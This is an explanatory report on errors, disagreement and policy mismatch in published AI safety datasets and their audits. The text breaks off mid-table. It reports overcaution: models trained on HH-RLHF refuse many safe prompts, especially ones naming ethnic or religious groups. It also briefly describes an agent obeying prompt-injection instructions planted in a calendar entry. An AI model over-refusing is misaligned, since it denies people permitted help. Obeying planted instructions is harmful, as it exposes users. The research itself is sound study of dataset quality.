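# Label errors and documentation drift in published AI safety datasets

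## What are AI safety datasets, and what counts as an error in them?

AI safety datasets are collections of text, usually with a judgement attached to each item. Developers use them to train language models (the programs behind chatbots) to avoid harmful output, and to test whether the training worked. Anyone can download the public ones from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites that host code and data. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counted 144 open datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024 alone. It also found that, across 29 releases of leading models, developers reported results on only 14 open safety datasets, six of which were used for just one release. An error in one of the popular datasets therefore affects the results reported for many models.

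### The four kinds of dataset

In a safe/unsafe classification dataset, each item is a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation, and its label marks it as safe or unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses one such dataset, DICES, which contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. In one conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, and the raters had to decide whether that reply was safe. Developers use such data to train guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts or answers.

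A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which one the annotator chose. Suppose a user asks how to get back at a neighbour who plays loud music. One answer suggests playing louder music at dawn, the other suggests writing a friendly note, and the annotator picks the note. The label is only a comparison, so the chosen answer can still be bad. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a well-known collection of such pairs.

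A red-teaming prompt set, such as AdvBench, is a list of harmful requests used to test whether a model refuses. "Write a glowing review of a restaurant I have never visited" would be a mild entry. The list needs no written labels, because including a request implies that a model should refuse it. If the request is harmless, this implicit label is wrong, and a model that correctly helps loses a point.

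Multiple-choice tests have an answer key. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A question in its style might be "What happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds?", with "they pass through the body" as the right answer and "they grow in the stomach" among the wrong ones. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. These two appeared most often in the 29 model releases, TruthfulQA in eight and BBQ in six.

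People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand. They were usually the researchers who published the dataset, and much less often crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Another 26 datasets were built from templates. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptive terms to get 459,800 test cases, so one clumsy pattern can affect thousands of items. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text from a language model, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones. Röttger and colleagues interpret this reuse as a sign that the field is maturing, but it can also carry old errors into new datasets.

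Labelling is a separate job, which may be done by crowdworkers, experts or other language models. The Qwen Team gathered more than 1.19 million training examples for its guard model, Qwen3Guard, and had several of its own Qwen models vote on labels for the unlabelled ones (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The labels chosen by vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 against a set labelled by humans. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged. A perfect score is 1, or 100 on the percentage scale.) The team still found enough noise in the labels to add a further cleaning step.

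### Error, disagreement and mismatch

Suppose the dataset containing the cough conversation tells annotators to judge only the chatbot's reply, and to mark it unsafe if it recommends a drug or a dose. An annotator who marks the reply unsafe has made a label error, because tea is neither. The label is wrong under the dataset's own stated rule, whatever anyone thinks of the advice. Such errors can come from a misclick or from misreading the task. The DICES instructions were to rate the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found annotators who marked conversations unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, even where the reply was fine.

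A vaguer rule might call a reply unsafe if it gives medical advice, which leaves it unclear whether suggesting tea for a cough counts. In DICES, college-educated annotators labelled the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. This is annotator disagreement, where careful people applying the same rule still choose different labels and no single label is plainly wrong. Many datasets keep only the majority vote, which hides the disagreement.

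A policy mismatch occurs when a label is correct under the dataset's rule but wrong under the rule a later user applies. Under the earlier rule about drugs and doses, "safe" is the right label for the reply about tea. But a company might download the dataset to train a guard model for its health app, and its own policy might treat any health advice without a disclaimer as a violation. Under that policy, the reply is unsafe. The annotator made no mistake, and changing the label could make it wrong for the next user, whose policy may be looser.

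In real cases, it can be hard to tell a label error from a policy mismatch. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models argue over whether an answer breaks a written policy, and used it to check existing labels. In JailJudge, a dataset for judging whether attacks on a model's safety training succeeded, they found the label "safe" on an answer explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. They call the label incorrect, and the answer is hard to defend as health advice. But they were applying a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The label is an error if JailJudge's own instructions also ruled out false health claims, and a policy mismatch if they didn't.

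Mismatch can move scores a long way. Qwen3Guard sorts items into safe, unsafe and "controversial", the last for items whose status depends on context or policy. The Qwen Team tested its largest version on two sets of labelled prompts, ToxicChat and Aegis, and scored each test twice:

| Dataset | F1 with "controversial" counted as unsafe | F1 with "controversial" counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
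| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The model stayed the same and only the handling of the middle category changed, but each dataset scored better under a different choice. Much of the gap comes from a more permissive rule, though someone who saw only the 68.9 might conclude that the model was weak or that ToxicChat had many bad labels. The team suspects that this reflects a difference in philosophy. Some dataset makers allow a borderline prompt because they expect the model to answer it sensibly, while others want to block it before it reaches the model.

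All of this assumes that a dataset has a labelling rule, and the rule often lacks detail. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular classification datasets, come with safe/unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines for annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how much such guidelines matter. The researchers split 60 annotators into three groups and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time on average. Those given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 73% of the time, no better than the 74% among those who went by personal feeling. Where a safety dataset offers little more than a short definition, many labels that look wrong cannot be shown to be errors.

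Annotators of preference data often disagree for reasons other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error.

### Repeats and documentation

Datasets can also have faults unrelated to labels, such as near-duplicates. A near-duplicate is an item so close to another in wording and intent that it adds almost no new information. "Write a fake restaurant review" and "Create a false review of a restaurant" are near-duplicates. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the other, so counting both overstates how much the test covers.

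Other faults are in the documentation. A dataset card is the description published beside a dataset on a hosting site. A datasheet is a longer, structured account of how people collected, labelled and maintained the data, and of its intended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) as a series of questions, covering everything from why the dataset was created to how it will be maintained after release. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data. The name comes from the specification sheets that ship with electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators describe the uses of their datasets most fully, and how they collected and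 processed the data least. This makes label errors harder to find, because they get in during collection and processing.

Even an accurate description of a dataset can become outdated. If the maintainers delete 200 faulty items without updating the card, it still gives the old total, and papers from before the deletion still report scores on the old files. Documentation drift is the growing gap between how papers, cards and datasheets describe a dataset and what the distributed files contain or what people use them for. A pinned revision, which is an exact, recorded version of the files, protects against this. It can be identified by a commit identifier (the code a hosting site gives each saved change) or a checksum (a short string computed from the contents of a file). Without a pinned revision, nobody can tell whether a label that an auditor found wrong is still in the dataset.

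### How to read an error rate

A claim like "ten per cent of the labels are wrong" can't be interpreted unless the reader knows who judged the labels, by what rule, and out of how many. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows this unusually clearly, though not on safety data. Four annotators marked, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a reason for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

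The annotators did not confirm 11.4% of their own labels and reasons, and these were spread across 37.6% of the sentence pairs. When the other annotators judged instead, the two rates rose to 17.2% and 51.6%. The same experiment therefore supports an "error rate" of 11% or 52%. Neither rate applies to the larger dataset, because the researchers drew the 500 pairs from those on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

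Using a language model as the judge does not solve this problem. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the drug and weapons items in BeaverTails, and pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. An audit's arbitrator is the person or model that gives the final verdict on a disputed label. If two possible arbitrators disagree this often, the choice between them can change the audit's result by more than the entire error rate that many audits report.

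*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), an MIT-led study, examined ten common test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers reviewed each item the researchers sent for checking. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, though VentureBeat reported 3.4%. The study became known for the idea that correcting labels can put small models ahead of large ones, but this happens only if enough of the test set was mislabelled. On the corrected version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed. On the mislabelled photographs alone, the ranking nearly reversed, with the top model falling to 29th place and the small ResNet-18 rising from last to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share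 of such photographs grew from about 3% to 9%. The study predates current models, and it gives a reason to check safety datasets but doesn't estimate how many of their labels are wrong.

ImageNet also shows how far a flip rate, the share of examined labels that an audit reverses, can differ from the error rate of the whole dataset. Software flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 photographs as likely errors, and crowdworkers rejected the label on 2,916 of those, a flip rate of 54%. Those 2,916 errors are 5.8% of the full set, but that figure is too low because it treats every unflagged photograph as correct. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged photographs, they counted 16% as errors, which raised the estimate for the full set to about 20%. More than half of that 16% were photographs that fitted two labels, which a more lenient rule would not have counted as errors.

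## How many safe/unsafe labels are wrong?

Three teams have recently rechecked safe/unsafe labels in the datasets behind guard models. They changed between 0% and 28% of the labels, depending on the dataset. These figures are not error rates for whole datasets, because one team sampled a few hundred conversations from each source, another picked prompts that were hard to classify, and the third let a single language model overrule the original labels. Two other teams relabelled large training collections without reporting an error rate, but their methods show how developers now handle disputed items.

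### The CourtGuard audit

Suleymanov and colleagues ran CourtGuard, their system of debating language models, on 1,785 items from eight datasets. It classified each answer using policies from MLCommons and OpenAI. Three people reviewed cases where CourtGuard's classification differed from the dataset's label, and a label was changed only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's classification. They reversed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat.

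The BeaverTails sample held 150 items and the ToxicChat sample 270, so the percentages represent 22 and 39 labels. With samples this small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 10–21% for BeaverTails and 11–19% for ToxicChat. The team balanced its samples across categories instead of drawing them at random, so these ranges don't apply to the full datasets.

Both percentages are shares of all the items sampled, including those whose labels CourtGuard agreed with, which nobody checked. The flip rate among the reviewed items must therefore have been higher. CourtGuard's best-scoring version disagreed with about 38 of the 150 BeaverTails labels and 75 of the 270 ToxicChat labels. If those were the cases the auditors reviewed, they found slightly more than half of the labels wrong.

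Suleymanov and colleagues describe the audit as a review of content that CourtGuard flagged as a violation despite the dataset's label. Such a review could only change safe labels to unsafe, but the published scores suggest that most corrections did the opposite. ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model from Google, classified almost everything in the BeaverTails sample as safe. Its accuracy was 18% against the original labels and 33% against the corrected ones. That is a gain of about 22 items, as many as the auditors reversed, so practically every correction changed an unsafe label to safe. This is partly because the sample had few safe labels to overturn, since the scores imply that about nine in ten were "unsafe".

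Most of the ToxicChat corrections also changed labels from unsafe to safe. In HarmBench, which tests whether attack prompts can get harmful answers out of a model, most corrections changed labels from safe to unsafe, and ShieldGemma 9B's accuracy fell from 43% to 36%. No model's score changed on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, so the auditors apparently changed none of its labels. Across all eight datasets, the number of unsafe labels fell only from 817 to 799, because corrections in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

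Some of the reversed labels are hard to defend. In BeaverTails, the answers labeled "unsafe" included one that described foxglove as a garden plant whose heart medicine is toxic in large amounts, one that explained that a pellet gun would hurt more than a BB gun, and one that listed what forensic investigators look for when they find a body. In HarmBench, an answer that named ingredients and steps for making fentanyl was labeled "safe".

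Other reversals are less convincing. One HarmBench prompt was a question about how to find "chop shops", garages that take stolen cars apart, in Los Angeles. In the paper's excerpt, the answer was to contact the police and the motor vehicle department and to ask at junkyards. The auditors changed its label from safe to unsafe because, they said, it gave actionable guidance for finding such garages. They were voting on whether they agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning, and people are more likely to reach a verdict when they have just read a confident argument for it. Their unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be.

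### Hard prompts in WildGuardMix

For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked six university students to label prompts from WildGuardMix without showing them the original labels or any model's classifications. For each prompt, the students wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to obtain, then rated the prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. They used WildGuardMix's own list of harm categories, so different definitions of harm are less likely to explain disagreements with the original labels. The researchers later merged the four ratings into safe and harmful.

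The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training data in WildGuardMix, ran them on the rest, and kept only prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35–65% likely to be harmful. They then removed about a tenth of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as unusable, which left 1,275 prompts.

The new labels matched the old ones on 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The chart's caption gives these figures as percentages of all prompts, and they add up to 100. The students therefore changed 27.5% of the labels they checked, or roughly 350. Ferrao and colleagues write, however, as if the 15.2% were a share of the prompts originally marked safe, and the 12.3% a share of those originally marked harmful.

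The same ambiguity affects the comparison between adversarial and plain prompts. Adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, for example as fiction or role play, made up 70.1% of the selected prompts. The paper gives the rate of change from safe to harmful as 18.7% for adversarial prompts and 7.0% for plain ones. Weighted by group size, these average 15.2%, so they too must be shares of all prompts in each group. Neither figure includes changes from harmful to safe.

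Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguises hid harmful intent from the automated systems behind the original labels more often than from people. The gap fits that explanation but does not show that the students were always right, and they agreed with each other only moderately. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). If the students used the two labels about equally often, any two of them disagreed on 20–25% of the shared prompts, almost as often as the students disagreed with the dataset.

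More than a thousand of the 1,275 prompts each had only one student arbitrator, who typically spent about a minute on the prompt. Each student also worked mainly on a separate band of the 35–65% range, so a strict or lenient student could shift the results for a whole band. The researchers give an example in which a request for an insult about someone's hairy back was rated "completely harmful", though plenty of people would call it only rude.

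The researchers also tested the new labels by training the same model twice on the same prompts, once with the original labels and once with the students' labels. The model's average F1 on other data rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students'. This suggests that the students' labels were better overall, even if many single labels are debatable. But the gain is small, at 1.1 points. For two other models in the paper, the 95% confidence interval around a similar average was more than two points wide.

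### Relabelling training data at scale

Training sets are too large for three people to review every dispute, so developers give most of the work to language models. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes how the company FutureAGI prepared data for its guard model of the same name. The team combined public datasets, including ToxicChat and the test portion of WildGuardMix, with private company data. Its rule sorted items into "passed" and "failed" for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed a new label for each item, with an explanation, and the team checked samples of the changes.

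Gemini changed 20.90% of 48,218 text labels. It moved 9,738 from failed to passed, which was 97% of the changes, and only 341 the other way. Avinash and colleagues blame the original labels, saying many were based on keywords and ignored context. Keyword labelling would produce this pattern, since a sentence can contain an offensive word without being abusive. The same pattern would appear if Gemini were too lenient, and the team that designed the process also checked the samples. The paper cites earlier controlled studies in which ignoring context led to wrong labels on about 5% of posts, far below the 21% that Gemini changed.

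A single model's biases matter less if several models must agree. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three small models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to label GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. Each model marked every sample as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to one or more of 15 categories. The team accepted a label if all three models agreed on both the safe/unsafe mark and any categories, as they did for 20,133 samples (62%).

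The other 12,327 conversations went to people. A data company supplied a stable core of 20 to 30 annotators, who had passed an exam on the categories. They made the final decision on each disputed conversation, using strict definitions and typical examples shown beside it. The authors reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations, and reviewers then inspected random samples of new work every day.

A sample could need human judgement even if the models agreed it was unsafe, so the 38% that did is neither an error rate nor a measure of disagreement about safety. In one GuardZoo sample, an AI agent looks up a doctor's appointment in a user's calendar and obeys instructions planted in the entry, giving someone permanent access to the user's smart lock. The final label lists three categories: agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. If two models both called this sample unsafe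 but one left out "cyberattack", it would still go to human review.

Mo and colleagues don't report how many of the source datasets' labels changed. They describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, although models alone decided most of the labels. If all three models make the same mistake, the wrong label enters the benchmark unnoticed. The daily inspections covered the annotators' work, which was on examples the models had already flagged.

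Both methods force every item into "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, added a third label for unstable cases. They started with 1,918,565 samples from public safety data and had GLM-5.1, a large language model, label each one. Where its label matched the original, they kept the sample. Where the two differed, GLM-5.1 labelled the sample three more times:

- If the three new runs agreed on a changed label, human experts checked it. They kept the correction or threw the sample out.
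- If the three runs split two to one, the sample became "borderline".

This process kept 1,121,574 samples, or 58%. The paper does not separate samples that experts rejected from samples lost to other filtering, so the discarded 42% isn't an error rate either. Of the 811,897 samples in the final training set, 5.51% are borderline because Liu and colleagues sampled the data to target a ratio of 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline.

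The extra label avoids presenting a contested judgement as fact. But it shows where one model's answers vary, which may not be where people disagree. GLM-5.1 could give the same answer three times on a prompt that divides human raters, or give different answers on one that any careful person would find easy. Prompts where GLM-5.1's answer matched the original label never went through this test, so a prompt that splits people evenly can still enter the training set labelled simply as safe or unsafe.

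### How much of this is error?

The evidence suggests that some of the labels counted as wrong in these figures were reasonable judgements that the auditors replaced with other reasonable ones. This evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others.

Policy mismatch clearly plays a large role in ToxicChat's apparent label errors. Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on the same 270 conversations with different policy documents. With the MLCommons policy alone, one version flagged 26% of the conversations that ToxicChat labels as unsafe. With OpenAI's usage policies added, it flagged 59%. An auditor using only the MLCommons policy would therefore have reported far more labels as wrong.

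Labels can also disagree because they describe different parts of a conversation. Several ToxicChat samples had an empty answer from the chatbot. The auditors judged the answer, so they marked these samples safe because an empty answer can't harm anyone. That is correct under their rule, but ToxicChat's label can reflect a toxic prompt or an attempt to trick the chatbot, so the disagreement doesn't show that ToxicChat's label is wrong. WildGuardMix separately records whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused, so anyone who needs a single safe/unsafe label has to decide how to combine the three.

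GuardZoo gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rule can matter. The released 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard matched GuardZoo's safe/unsafe labels on 77% of test items, and on 89% after training on other GuardZoo items. Some of that gain is probably general improvement, but some must come from learning GuardZoo's rule for what counts as unsafe.

The share of true errors among the 22 reversed BeaverTails labels is unknown, because Suleymanov and colleagues show only five of these cases and do not sort the 22 by cause. They attribute most of the reversals to mismatch and stress that a reversed label does not mean the dataset is wrong, but elsewhere in the same paper they call the reversed labels noise and errors. As they describe BeaverTails' rule, a question and answer together count as safe if the answer removes the risk, even when the question is harmful. The foxglove question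 was harmless and the answer warned about the poison, so "unsafe" looks like a label error under that rule.

The other part of the objection is that annotators disagree, as DICES records. CourtGuard found such disagreement in its own test set of 850 answers, most of them produced by attacks on a model's safety training. Its annotators all used the same written policy, from MLCommons, but still disagreed about some answers. They were unanimous on 87.7% of answers, averaged across nine groups, but on only 64% of those produced by an attack that hides the harmful request behind indirect clues.

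Most of the 22 labels that the audit reversed, out of 150 sampled, probably have a cause other than ordinary disagreement, such as a real error, a different rule or the influence of CourtGuard's arguments. The original BeaverTails annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe/unsafe judgements, which leaves about 18% in dispute, more than the 14.67% that the audit reversed. But the audit reversed a label only when all three auditors opposed it. If an item divides people evenly and the auditors judge it independently, the chance of this is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Even if all 150 items were that evenly divided, the expected number of reversals would be about 19. With agreement above 80%, only a minority of items can be, so ordinary disagreement should produce fewer reversals than that.

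The WildGuardMix result has no such protection. One student's opinion was usually enough to change a label, so disagreement could account for most of the 27.5%. The researchers had also selected the prompts most likely to cause disagreement, and the rate on ordinary prompts would presumably be much lower.

The table below sets the five projects side by side. Their results measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into one error rate.

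| Study | Labels checked | Final judge | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleymanov and colleagues | 150 from BeaverTails, 270 from ToxicChat | Three people, unanimous, reviewing CourtGuard's objections | MLCommons and OpenAI policies | 14.67% and 14.44% of sampled labels reversed, mostly from unsafe to safe |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 hard prompts from WildGuardMix | Usually one student, who did not see the old label | WildGuardMix's harm categories, applied to the user's intent | 27.5% changed: 15.2% to harmful, 12.3% to safe |
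| Avinash and colleagues | 48,218 texts from public and private data | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with samples checked by the authors | FutureAGI's four safety categories | 20.90% changed, 97% of them to "passed" |
| Mo and colleagues | 32,460 samples from nine datasets | Three models if they agreed, otherwise trained annotators | GuardZoo's 15 categories | 38% sent to people; number of changed labels not reported |
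| Liu and colleagues | 1,918,565 samples from public safety data | GLM-5.1, with experts checking consistent changes | DT-Guard's intent, risk and safety labels | 58% kept; number of changed labels not reported |

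## What do the preference labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF record?

The harm labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF record which of two answers an annotator found less harmful, not whether either was harmless. Many of the answers marked as better are harmful by any ordinary standard. These labels are not errors, because the annotators only had to compare the two answers, but it is a mistake for developers to treat "less harmful" as "safe".

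### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Anthropic built HH-RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate collections. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. The researchers, who wanted to test a training method, gave the workers no definition of harm and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

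In the harmlessness part, the answer marked "chosen" is therefore the one the worker did not pick. The worker only had to judge the other answer worse, so the "chosen" answer can be a polite refusal, a string of punctuation or slightly less useful instructions for a crime. The conversation then continued from the worse answer, so later turns often follow a harmful answer from the chatbot.

The workers could rate how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so a choice between a refusal and full instructions for a crime counts as much as a choice between two similar insults.

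Anthropic selected its regular workers for writing quality and did not filter them by how well their labels matched anyone else's. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. On about 320 test comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The test set mixed both parts of the dataset, so agreement on harm alone could be higher or lower.

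Bai and colleagues found that earlier versions of their models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They blamed too much training on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and traced part of the problem to the data, which showed models what to avoid but rarely what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. They planned to ask workers to choose the best answer instead. In early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harmful replies sometimes got confused and picked the wrong answer.

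### What the "chosen" answers contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset in three ways: they read a sample, trained models on it and surveyed the papers that cite it. For the first part, they drew a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmlessness part, about 4,200, and sorted them into three categories:

- Acceptable (11.8%): the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. When a user called old people a burden to society, one chatbot replied that this sounded unfair.
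- Unhelpful (44.5%): the chatbot failed to perform. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question or asked for more information. Asked for a list of perverse words, one returned the unfilled placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".
- Harmful (43.7%): the chatbot complied with a harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority. Asked how to pay a worker off the books, one recommended advertisements for buying a slave.

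One pair in the paper shows how a harmful answer can be correctly labeled "chosen". A user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. In one answer, the chatbot suggests picking a different homeless person, and in the other, it suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. An annotator could reasonably judge the second answer worse and label the first "chosen".

The 43.7% is therefore the share of pairs in which even the better answer was harmful, not an error rate. To count wrong labels, an auditor would have to compare both answers in each pair, as automated audits of HH-RLHF have attempted.

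The three shares are more reliable than the individual labels. The authors did the annotation themselves, with one label per conversation. They labelled 400 conversations a second time and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which implies that the two labels differed on roughly 30% of them. The totals stayed close, at 184 and 183 unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. The second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one of them must be wrong. In one case, the annotators disagreed on whether it was harmful or acceptable for a chatbot to say it wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational.

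The definition of "acceptable" is also narrow. Some crowdworkers asked harmless questions, such as what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward. A correct answer to these is neither a refusal nor an explanation of harm, and it fits none of the three categories well. The 11.8% may therefore understate the share of unobjectionable answers.

### What models learned from the labels

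For the second part of the audit, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked old models because newer ones have often had safety training already, which would hide the effect of the dataset. They trained three versions of each model, one on the helpfulness part only, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

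The researchers first trained the models to imitate the chosen answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot without a separate reward model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They tested each version on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and collected 25 answers to every prompt.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
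|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

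The models clearly learned something about safety from the harmlessness labels. When trained on the full dataset, all three refused unsafe prompts far more often than safe ones, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts.

Some of these refusals were failures to understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which chatbots also use when they don't understand. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised, said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% from the version trained only on the helpfulness data. This fits the first part of the audit, in which nearly half of the chosen answers sampled from the harmlessness data were failures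 of this kind.

The refusals also varied by group. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts from XSTest. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign that a prompt is unsafe.

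The filtered version refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term, which supports this explanation. Filtering removed only about 4% of the training examples. But on XSTest as a whole, all three filtered models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia refused slightly more safe ones.

These figures come from models with fewer than three billion parameters, trained with one method. Bai and colleagues collected most of the data with a 52-billion-parameter model, and found that larger reward models were better at handling helpfulness and harmlessness together. Current models can already distinguish a question about contracts from a threat, so they might learn fewer of these habits from the same data.

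### How other papers treat the trade-off

The third part of the audit surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. The auditors excluded four because they couldn't access them or found no real discussion of the work. Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. The audit lists 16 that used the dataset, eight for safety work and eight to test general training methods.

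Half of the surveyed papers mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax". According to Chehbouni and colleagues, later papers treat this as an inevitable consequence of safety, though Bai and colleagues had linked it partly to how they collected their data. Some conflict is real, since a chatbot cannot both explain how to kill someone and refuse to, but refusing a harmless question because it mentions a religion doesn't make anyone safer. The survey searched for words such as "balance" and "tax" and then looked at how each paper used them, so it shows how common the idea is but not whether HH-RLHF caused it.

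### How PKU-SafeRLHF differs

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with both absolute and relative labels. The absolute labels mark each of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, and give harm categories and a severity level for the unsafe ones. The relative labels cover 166,800 preference pairs.

The dataset has many harmful answers by design. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to produce questions that violate safety guidelines. Small Llama-family models then answered the prompts. The team had trained these models to follow instructions and deliberately avoided the ready-made chat versions. To get a second, different answer to a prompt, the team generated ten alternatives to the first answer, kept the three least similar to it, discarded garbled text and picked one of the rest at random.

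For PKU-SafeRLHF, 28 annotators worked with suggestions from GPT-4. They first checked each answer, together with its question, against 19 harm categories, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared the two answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Under the guidelines, they had to name a safer answer even when both had the same severity level, unless the two were nearly identical.

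In one published example, a user asks how to hack a government database and steal classified information. Both answers recommend deceptive emails that carry malware. The annotators marked each answer "unsafe" and "severe harm", then marked the second as less harmful. Someone who downloads only the preference label would not know that the dataset also classifies the less harmful answer as severely harmful.

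Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on 83.8% of judgements in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 63% in HH-RLHF. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the PKU annotators had detailed written rules and saw GPT-4's analysis before deciding, and both can raise agreement.

### What a safety filter removed

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o-mini judge every answer against a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, it judged only 6.6% of the chosen answers unsafe, but it also judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe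 rejected one.

The published percentages are enough to work out what the other pairs looked like:

| GPT-4o-mini's judgement | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
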